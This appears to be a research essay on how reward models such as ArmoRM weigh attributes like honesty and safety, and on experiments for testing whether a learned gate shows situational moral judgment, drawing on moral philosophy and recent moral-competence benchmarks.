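In this experiment, a plain sum with a length weight of 0.5 scores a long correct answer (1) above a short wrong one (0.5), yet training still favoured brevity. So a weight that ranks answers correctly may still fail to produce the right priority in the trained model. The same could happen with ArmoRM, whose scores are also meant for training. Its gate could give honesty a suitable weight, and the resulting language model could still improve mostly on whichever attributes are easier.

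Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, found a gap in the conditional design because it restrains the secondary reward only when an answer fails. They call a reward "gated" when a failing answer's score on it cannot exceed its score on the task's main reward, which is unrelated to a gate like ArmoRM's. Suppose a model writes eight correct answers and one of them scores 0.01 lower on length. Standardising magnifies this difference and gives that answer a score of −2.47. In a group with four correct and four wrong answers, where all the correct ones get full marks for length, a wrong answer gets −1.87. A slightly long correct answer in the first group therefore scores lower than a wrong answer in the second.

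CONCUR replaces the secondary scores with the closest ones that meet two conditions. An answer that does better on the main reward cannot get a lower secondary score than one that does worse, and all answers with full marks on the main reward get the same secondary score. An answer's credit for brevity thus depends on the other answers in the group, whereas ArmoRM's sum scores each answer on its own. Across 15 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, instruction following and writing, the default version averaged 58.7, 64.0 and 59.1 on three models, compared with 54.3, 58.4 and 53.9 for GDPO. Dropping the secondary rewards raised the mathematics scores by more than seven points but lowered the writing scores by more than four. Halving their weights did worse on average than CONCUR for all three models, so CONCUR's gain does not come merely from giving the secondary rewards less weight.

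A follower of Ross would not want to apply CONCUR's first condition to duties, because it would bring back the strict priority that Ross's accident case rules out. Leng and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is wrong wherever a designer would let a secondary reward outweigh a small difference in the main one.

A plain sum can be almost as strict if the weights are unequal enough. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents 98 small simulated dilemmas in the style of the trolley problem and ranks the moral norms that apply in each. In one dilemma, an agent can let a trolley kill five people, divert it so that it kills three, or push one bystander onto the track to save the five. The norms are to avoid personally harming someone and to minimise deaths. Rosen and colleagues set the weights, here 200 to 1, so that a difference of 0.01 on the higher norm outweighs any difference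 on the lower one. If avoiding personal harm comes first, diverting the trolley scores 0.997, doing nothing 0.995 and pushing 0.004. If minimising deaths comes first, pushing scores 0.796, diverting 0.403 and doing nothing 0.005.

Unlike the scores in such a simulation, a reward model's scores are imprecise. With weights of 200 to 1, even an error of 0.05, like that of the helpfulness head in the model card example, would outweigh every other consideration. Rosen and colleagues justify ranked norms with research in moral psychology, which they take to show that people organise norms in hierarchies that depend on context. If the order changes with context, as that research suggests, a gate that can reorder the weights may model people better than a fixed ranking.

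### Decision trees over attributes

Min Li, of the open-source project RLHFlow, replaced the weighted sum with a decision tree in 2025. The tree compares two answers on the five HelpSteer2 attributes by applying up to three tests in sequence, such as whether one answer leads on helpfulness by more than some threshold. Each result determines the next test, and the last result gives a probability that people prefer the first answer. A tree can therefore let coherence matter only when two answers are nearly equal in helpfulness and correctness, whereas a given lead in coherence always adds the same amount to a sum with fixed weights.

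The trees also provide some evidence about how people combine considerations. The tree Li fitted to people's choices split first on helpfulness, then on correctness and then on coherence. The tree for GPT-4o's choices was very similar, while the tree for Llama-3.1-8B began with verbosity. A fitted tree starts with whichever attribute best predicts the choices, so the order of the splits doesn't show that people work through a list of questions. Someone who added up weighted scores could produce the same tree if helpfulness had a large weight. The attributes also measure quality, and helpfulness is already close to an overall verdict, so the trees provide little evidence about how people weigh honesty against harm.

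Li built a reward model by giving a Skywork model five attribute heads and fitting a tree to their scores. It scored 95.4 on RewardBench, against 94.3 for the original model, and a smaller version scored 94.5, against 93.1 for its original. The original models output a single score, so these results do not show that a tree does better than a weighted sum of the same five attributes.

Li's trees would also fail on the antibiotics question, because their only inputs are the differences between two answers' scores. The accurate pair and the inaccurate pair both differ by 0 on accuracy and by 0.6 on persuasiveness, so a tree has to treat them alike. A tree that took the scores themselves could first split on whether both answers are accurate, then favour the more persuasive answer if they are and the less persuasive one if they aren't.

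Thresholds can make preferences cyclic. Suppose a tree picks the more helpful answer if it leads by more than 0.03, and otherwise picks the more correct one. Let answers A, B and C score 0.54, 0.52 and 0.50 on helpfulness and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on correctness. B beats A and C beats B, because the gaps in helpfulness are too small to count, but A beats C, because a gap of 0.04 is large enough. Separate weights for each pair could also produce this kind of cycle, but a single total for each answer rules it out.

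## What situational judgment requires and how to test a gate for it

Situational judgment is the ability to see which considerations matter in a particular case and how much each matters, even when the case is unlike earlier ones. ArmoRM's gate could show only part of this ability, because it sets its weights from the prompt alone, without using the answers. Experiments could still largely settle whether the weights reflect judgment in this limited sense.

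### Perception and skill

Ross thought that the decision in a particular case rests with perception. The philosopher John McDowell, whose work inspired many particularists, developed a similar idea in 1979. On his account, people who know what to do usually know it because experience and upbringing have taught them to see situations "in a certain distinctive way", not because they have worked it out from universal principles. A good host, for instance, notices that a guest has gone quiet and sees that it is time to change the subject.

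The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on particularism raises two difficulties for this model. First, people also make moral judgments about acts that nobody has performed yet, such as keeping a friend's secret next week, and there is nothing to perceive in those cases. Second, an act cannot be wrong as a brute fact. Some other feature of the act must make it wrong, and a good judge should respond to that feature. Generalists add that perception and principles are compatible, since a fluent speaker can see at once that a sentence is ungrammatical even though grammar has rules.

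Other particularists compare moral judgment to a skill. Dancy once described it as a "contentless ability" to discern what matters when it matters, but many sympathisers want to say more. On one version, the skill is applying generalisations that have exceptions, which is largely a matter of recognising the exceptions. Richard Holton reads "lying is wrong" as the claim that an act is wrong if it is a lie and "that's it", meaning that no other moral principle takes over given the facts. Mark Lance and Margaret Little hold that lying is wrong under normal conditions, and that conditions are not normal when a murderer at the door wants to know where someone is hiding.

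Generalists reply that a skill requires patterns for it to track, and McKeever and Ridge make this point in their version of the pattern argument. A skilled judge need not use principles as premises, just as people can reason validly without citing the rules of logic. Some critics answer that principles with built-in exceptions would explain such a skill equally well.

An experiment does not need to settle this dispute, because both sides are trying to explain the same performance. A skilled judge notices the features that matter and ignores the rest, handles new kinds of cases, and reaches a verdict because of the features that justify it.

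A gate handles only part of situational judgment. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, divide moral judgment into three questions: which features of a situation are morally relevant, how they contribute to the evaluation of each option, and which options are therefore right or permissible. Their example is a system deciding whether to remove a post with the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War. The picture shows a naked child and is an important historical document, and the platform's audience affects how much each fact matters. If removing the post gets 3 moral points and keeping it gets 4, a rule that permits any option with a positive score would permit both.

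ArmoRM has no such rule, so it ranks answers without classifying any as permissible. Wang and colleagues largely settled which considerations are relevant when they chose the 19 attributes. The gate still has to detect facts, such as the user's age, that are not attributes but affect how much an attribute matters.

### The objection from the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* that machines cannot exercise moral judgment. They are writing about autonomous weapons, but most of their argument applies more widely. They hold that no list of rules can capture human moral judgment, which requires abilities such as perceiving facts as moral considerations, imagining how things might be for others, or revising one's principles and verdicts in light of each other. In their view, robots cannot have these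 abilities even in principle.

They also argue that a machine whose decisions exactly matched a good person's would still not make them for the right reasons. They compare it to a racist who joins a just war for the chance to kill members of a group he hates. Even if he obeys every law of war, there is still something morally wrong with what he does.

The argument from rules has less force against a system that learns from cases. Nobody wrote rules for ArmoRM's gate, so even if moral judgment can't be reduced to rules, that doesn't show a gate couldn't learn it from examples, as people partly do. Learning from examples does not supply the other abilities, though. A person who reaches a disturbing verdict can rethink the principle behind it, while the gate stays the same until someone retrains it.

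The argument from reasons is harder to answer, because a gate has no motives and does not act. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview, grants that current language models lack moral competence if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. In a weaker sense, moral competence is the capacity to identify and evaluate relevant considerations and make judgments that suit the context.

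Even in the weaker sense, reasons can still be tested. One could expose the racist soldier by varying the enemy's ethnicity and the justice of the war separately and asking when he would still want to fight. To test a gate, one can similarly vary the facts that justify a high weight on safety separately from the words that usually accompany them.

### Tests of models that reason in words

Most existing tests of moral competence are for language models that write out a verdict or an argument. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, AAAI 2026) surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025. All but one asked models for verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with a reference standard, such as crowdworkers' judgments. Only 23 examined how models weigh the relevant features of a case, and only three tested whether models can tell that they need more information.

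Nearly all the papers Snoswell and colleagues reviewed described their cases so neatly that the relevant features were obvious. They compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%. One paper gave models a raw stream of information to pick through. Thirty-three papers asked models to justify their verdicts, but none investigated whether the justification had produced the verdict.

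Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested how neat case descriptions affect language models' performance. They asked six models to list the morally relevant features of a case and give them weights adding up to 100. This is fairly close to a gate's task. In each of two experiments, nearly 600 people compared the models' responses with one another and with a lay person's. On 12 cases from published datasets, no model did significantly worse than the lay responses on any measure, and three did better at weighting. On 12 new cases with the relevant features scattered among irrelevant details, three models did worse than the lay responses at identifying those features, and two did worse at weighting them.

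The largest gap was 0.35 on the log-odds scale, meaning people would prefer the lay response about 59% of the time. That is a modest gap, and the researchers had picked the best of several lay responses for each case. The new cases also differed from the old ones in that no model could have been trained on them. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the design is still useful.

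*MoReBench* (2025) scores the reasoning instead of the verdict. It has 1,000 scenarios, for which 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria, each weighted from −3 to +3. One criterion for a scenario about AI chess tutors is that the reasoning should connect students' reliance on the tutor with weaker play in tournaments. Across 14 models, the reasoning met 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 47.9% of those about integrating conflicting considerations logically. The paper's text gives the second figure as 41.5%, which doesn't match its per-model results.

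These figures may make the models look worse than they are. When experts wrote about 500 words of high-quality reasoning on 30 of the cases, they averaged only 0.53 out of 1. Other experts argued for the opposite conclusions and scored 0.55, so the criteria do not seem to favour one verdict. Still, Zhu and Lazar (2026) observe in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that recent research on moral competence has reached broadly pessimistic conclusions.

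The best template for testing a gate comes from Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*. They gave nine language models three simulated jobs. In one, the model monitors an industrial site where a chemical leak is developing, and its instructions are to wait for legal review before intervening. They wrote each scenario in five wordings at each of five levels of stakes, then ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times. A coherent agent's decisions may change with the stakes but should not change with the wording.

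Wording alone changed how often a model took a given action by as much as 99 percentage points. For eight of the nine models, it changed the rate by more than 50 points in at least one scenario. Responses to the stakes were much more orderly, with marked reversals in only five of the 27 combinations of model and scenario. When the job was to sell upgrades and the customer was elderly and confused, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96% of the time at the lowest price and 2% at the highest. So a model can respond sensibly to a relevant feature and still be very sensitive to irrelevant ones.

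None of these results applies directly to a gate. ArmoRM's gate writes no argument, so MoReBench's criteria can't be used to score it. A large model's success at discussing a case doesn't show that a small network can find suitable weights from one list of features produced by Llama-3 8B. Some of the failures may come from generating text step by step, which a gate does not do.

A gate is in one respect easier to study than a model that justifies its verdicts in writing. ArmoRM's weights and scores determine its ranking by simple arithmetic, whereas a written justification may have little to do with the verdict. But it remains unclear why the gate produces those weights.

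### An agent with explicit reasons

In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) instead builds an agent whose reasons are explicit. A simulated robot has to carry a package across a narrow bridge, where people may be standing in the way or may have fallen into the water. If the robot ignores someone who is drowning, a "moral judge" tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue. The robot then adds a default rule that it is obliged to rescue anyone in the water. Another default rule forbids pushing people off the bridge, and further feedback teaches the robot which rule has priority when it can't obey both.

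In the first experiments, the robot learned such reasons and acted on them. Like a gate, it learns from cases, but it learns rules that anyone can read, in which each obligation follows from a named fact. However, it is given propositions such as "there is a person in the water", whereas a gate would have to work out from a rambling message that someone is in danger.

### Which differences should matter

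A test also needs an account of which details should change the weights. *Accounting for Context* adjusts an agent's trust in whole moral theories, but its suggestions can also apply to attributes. It suggests relying less on predicted benefits when remote consequences are uncertain, and less on rules made for ordinary situations when the situation is new. For example, a ban on vehicles in a park should not stop an ambulance, and a robot with orders to prevent harm should not stop someone from cutting open a patient's windpipe to help them breathe.

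Adding an option can also change what duty requires. Suppose a driverless car in a tunnel can save three pedestrians only by swerving into the wall, which would probably kill its passenger. If the car could instead scrape along the wall, risking injury to the passenger and serious injury to one pedestrian, sacrificing the passenger may go beyond what duty requires. A gate could take the extra option into account only if the prompt mentioned it.

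The same paper shows what can happen when weights differ between options. A robot must choose between two burning rooms, and two moral theories score the left room 1 and 4 and the right room 0 and 3, so both prefer the left. The context gives the theories weights of 0.6 and 0.4 for the left room and 0.13 and 0.87 for the right. The totals are then

left: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2,

right: 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61.

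The right room wins although both theories prefer the left. *Accounting for Context* likens this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses in the combined data, and says it is not necessarily a flaw. In a reward model, ranking an answer lower when it is better on every attribute would be hard to defend. ArmoRM avoids this because it applies the same positive weights to both answers. An answer with higher corrected scores on every attribute wins whatever the weights are, so a test of the gate should use only pairs in which each answer has a higher corrected score on at least one attribute.

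### Fixed and shuffled weights

A natural first test compares the gate with the best fixed weights, trained on the same pairs with the same attribute heads. Wang and colleagues report this comparison for ArmoRM outside their main results table, and the gate performed better. Neither that result nor Li and colleagues' comparison with equal weights is specific to pairs in which moral considerations conflict.

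Shuffling the weights across prompts would show how much accuracy depends on matching them to the right prompt. The experimenter gives each prompt the weights the gate chose for another, randomly picked prompt and measures how far accuracy falls. If it hardly falls, choosing weights for each prompt contributes very little to accuracy.

Shuffling within one kind of prompt is more informative. Suppose all the prompts ask for comments on a manuscript. Half of the writers are about to send theirs to a publisher, and half wrote theirs as a gift for a dying relative. Annotators prefer a candid answer to a kind one 85% of the time for the first group and 25% for the second. A gate that has learned only the average for manuscripts always favours candour and is right 55% of the time, with or without shuffling. A gate that distinguishes the two groups is right 80% of the time, and shuffling lowers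 its accuracy to 50%.

### Changing one detail

A large drop would show that the gate responds to something in the prompt, but not whether it responds to the right thing. An experimenter can test this by changing one detail of the prompt at a time and comparing the ratio of the safety weight to the helpfulness weight. Unlike a single weight, this ratio can be compared between prompts regardless of the units. The ratios below are invented.

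| The user wants to open, without a key, | What changed | Ratio a good judge might give |
|---|---|---|
| their own grey filing cabinet | starting point | 0.25 |
| their own green filing cabinet | an irrelevant detail | 0.25 |
| their boss's cabinet, before the boss gets back | a relevant detail | 1 |
| their boss's cabinet, because the boss has lost the key and asked for help | similar words, but with permission | 0.25 |

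The last row tests what the gate responds to. If the gate has only learned that "boss" and "cabinet" often appear together in suspicious requests, the ratio will rise in both of the last two rows. A harder version would bury the relevant detail in a long description of the office, as in the new cases from Kilov and colleagues.

Other people should predict the direction of each shift before anyone looks at the weights. Suppose each prompt has one relevant change and five irrelevant ones, such as rewordings. If a gate reacted to all six alike, the relevant change would produce the largest shift one time in six, and half of those shifts would go in the predicted direction, so the gate would pass about 8% of the prompts by chance. The test must include relevant changes because fixed weights never move and would pass any test of stability. Libert and colleagues similarly worry that their measures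 could reward rigid rule-following.

Another check is to raise the stakes in steps. If the boss's cabinet contains stationery, then colleagues' addresses, then medical records, the ratio should rise or stay level at each step.

As in the earlier comparison of risky and harmless prompts, the gate's training data should make the safety score equally informative whether or not the prompt contains the relevant detail. The experimenter should also check whether a shift in the weights changes which answer is chosen. Because the attribute heads also read the prompt, this check should keep the scores from the original prompt and apply the weights from the altered one.

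### Leaving out whole kinds of situation

A gate could pass all of these tests by learning many narrow averages, one for manuscripts on their way to a publisher and another for gifts to dying relatives. Training the gate without a whole kind of situation and then testing it on that kind would rule this out. A random split of the data would not, because nearly every test prompt would have very similar prompts in the training set.

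The kinds should differ in moral structure as well as topic. For example, one could remove every prompt in which helping the user would break a promise to someone else, whether the promise concerns a surprise party or a business deal. Exceptions to familiar patterns would also make good test cases. For instance, someone trying to save a choking patient might ask how to cut into the patient's throat. If the gate has learned only to put a high weight on safety when such words appear, it will give the wrong weights.

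The main result is how much of the gate's lead over fixed weights remains on new kinds of situation. If the lead is four points on familiar kinds and three on new ones, most of what the gate learned carries over. If the lead disappears, the gate has probably learned a separate average for each familiar kind. Some loss would be acceptable, since even defenders of moral skill allow that it can fail in completely new circumstances.

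The kinds of case removed from the gate's data will never be entirely new to the model, because the backbone's training data included text about promises and emergencies. Removing them therefore tests only what the gate has learned about weighing.

### Reasoned verdicts

All the tests so far could use ordinary annotators' choices as the standard, and a conditional average does best at matching those choices. Tests should also use verdicts from people who have studied each case, given their reasons and answered objections. The informative cases are those in which these judges largely agree with one another but disagree with most ordinary annotators.

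On such a pair, the gated model's preference must agree with either the majority or the careful judges. If the model has learned only the majority's trade-offs, it should agree with the careful judges well under half the time. Agreement with them on 60% of 200 pairs would be almost three standard errors above an even split and hard to explain as chance.

Finding the careful judges is the difficult part. In the second experiment by Kilov and colleagues, the assessors rated professional philosophers no higher than lay people on any measure, and MoReBench's experts wrote equally good arguments for opposite conclusions. Snoswell and colleagues think that reasonable people can disagree about most moral problems above a certain level of complexity, and would ask only that a model's verdicts fall within an acceptable range. The test should therefore leave out cases on which careful judges remain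 divided. Choosing the judges is itself a moral decision, and Baum and Slavkovik argue that developers can't avoid such decisions by aggregating people's preferences.

### Telling judgment from an average

The two hypotheses make different predictions for each test.

| Test | If the gate has learned a conditional average | If it has something like judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling weights within one kind of prompt | accuracy hardly falls, unless the averages are very narrow | accuracy falls clearly |
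| Changing a relevant detail | weights follow the words that usually go with it | weights follow the detail, however the user phrases it |
| Changing an irrelevant detail | weights may shift if the detail was common in one kind of training prompt | weights hardly shift |
| Leaving out a kind of situation | the lead over fixed weights mostly disappears | much of the lead remains |
| Pairs on which careful judges oppose the majority | sides with the majority | usually sides with the careful judges |

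The last two rows should count the most, because a gate that only looked up narrow enough averages could pass the others. A gate may well pass every row except the last. It would have learned to apply the majority's trade-offs to new situations, which is more than looking up an average, but it would also have learned the majority's mistakes.

If a gate passed every test, calling its weights an average would describe how it learned them but little of what it could do. Purves and colleagues could still object that the gate had no reasons of its own, but that objection would apply to any reward model, however good its weights.

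A failure would be harder to interpret. The training data may contain too few conflicts between duties, or the heads may score honesty and safety too crudely for any weights to help. One test would be to replace the gate's weights with those of a current language model, asked to divide 100 points among the same 19 attributes for each prompt. If the language model's weights passed where the gate's failed, the problem would be in the gate or its training data, not in the attribute heads or the weighted sum.

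Most of this would take little compute. ArmoRM's gate trains in minutes, so retraining it 20 times, leaving out a different kind of situation each time, would take under four hours. Collecting the reasoned verdicts would take far more work, since even a few hundred cases would need several careful judges each.
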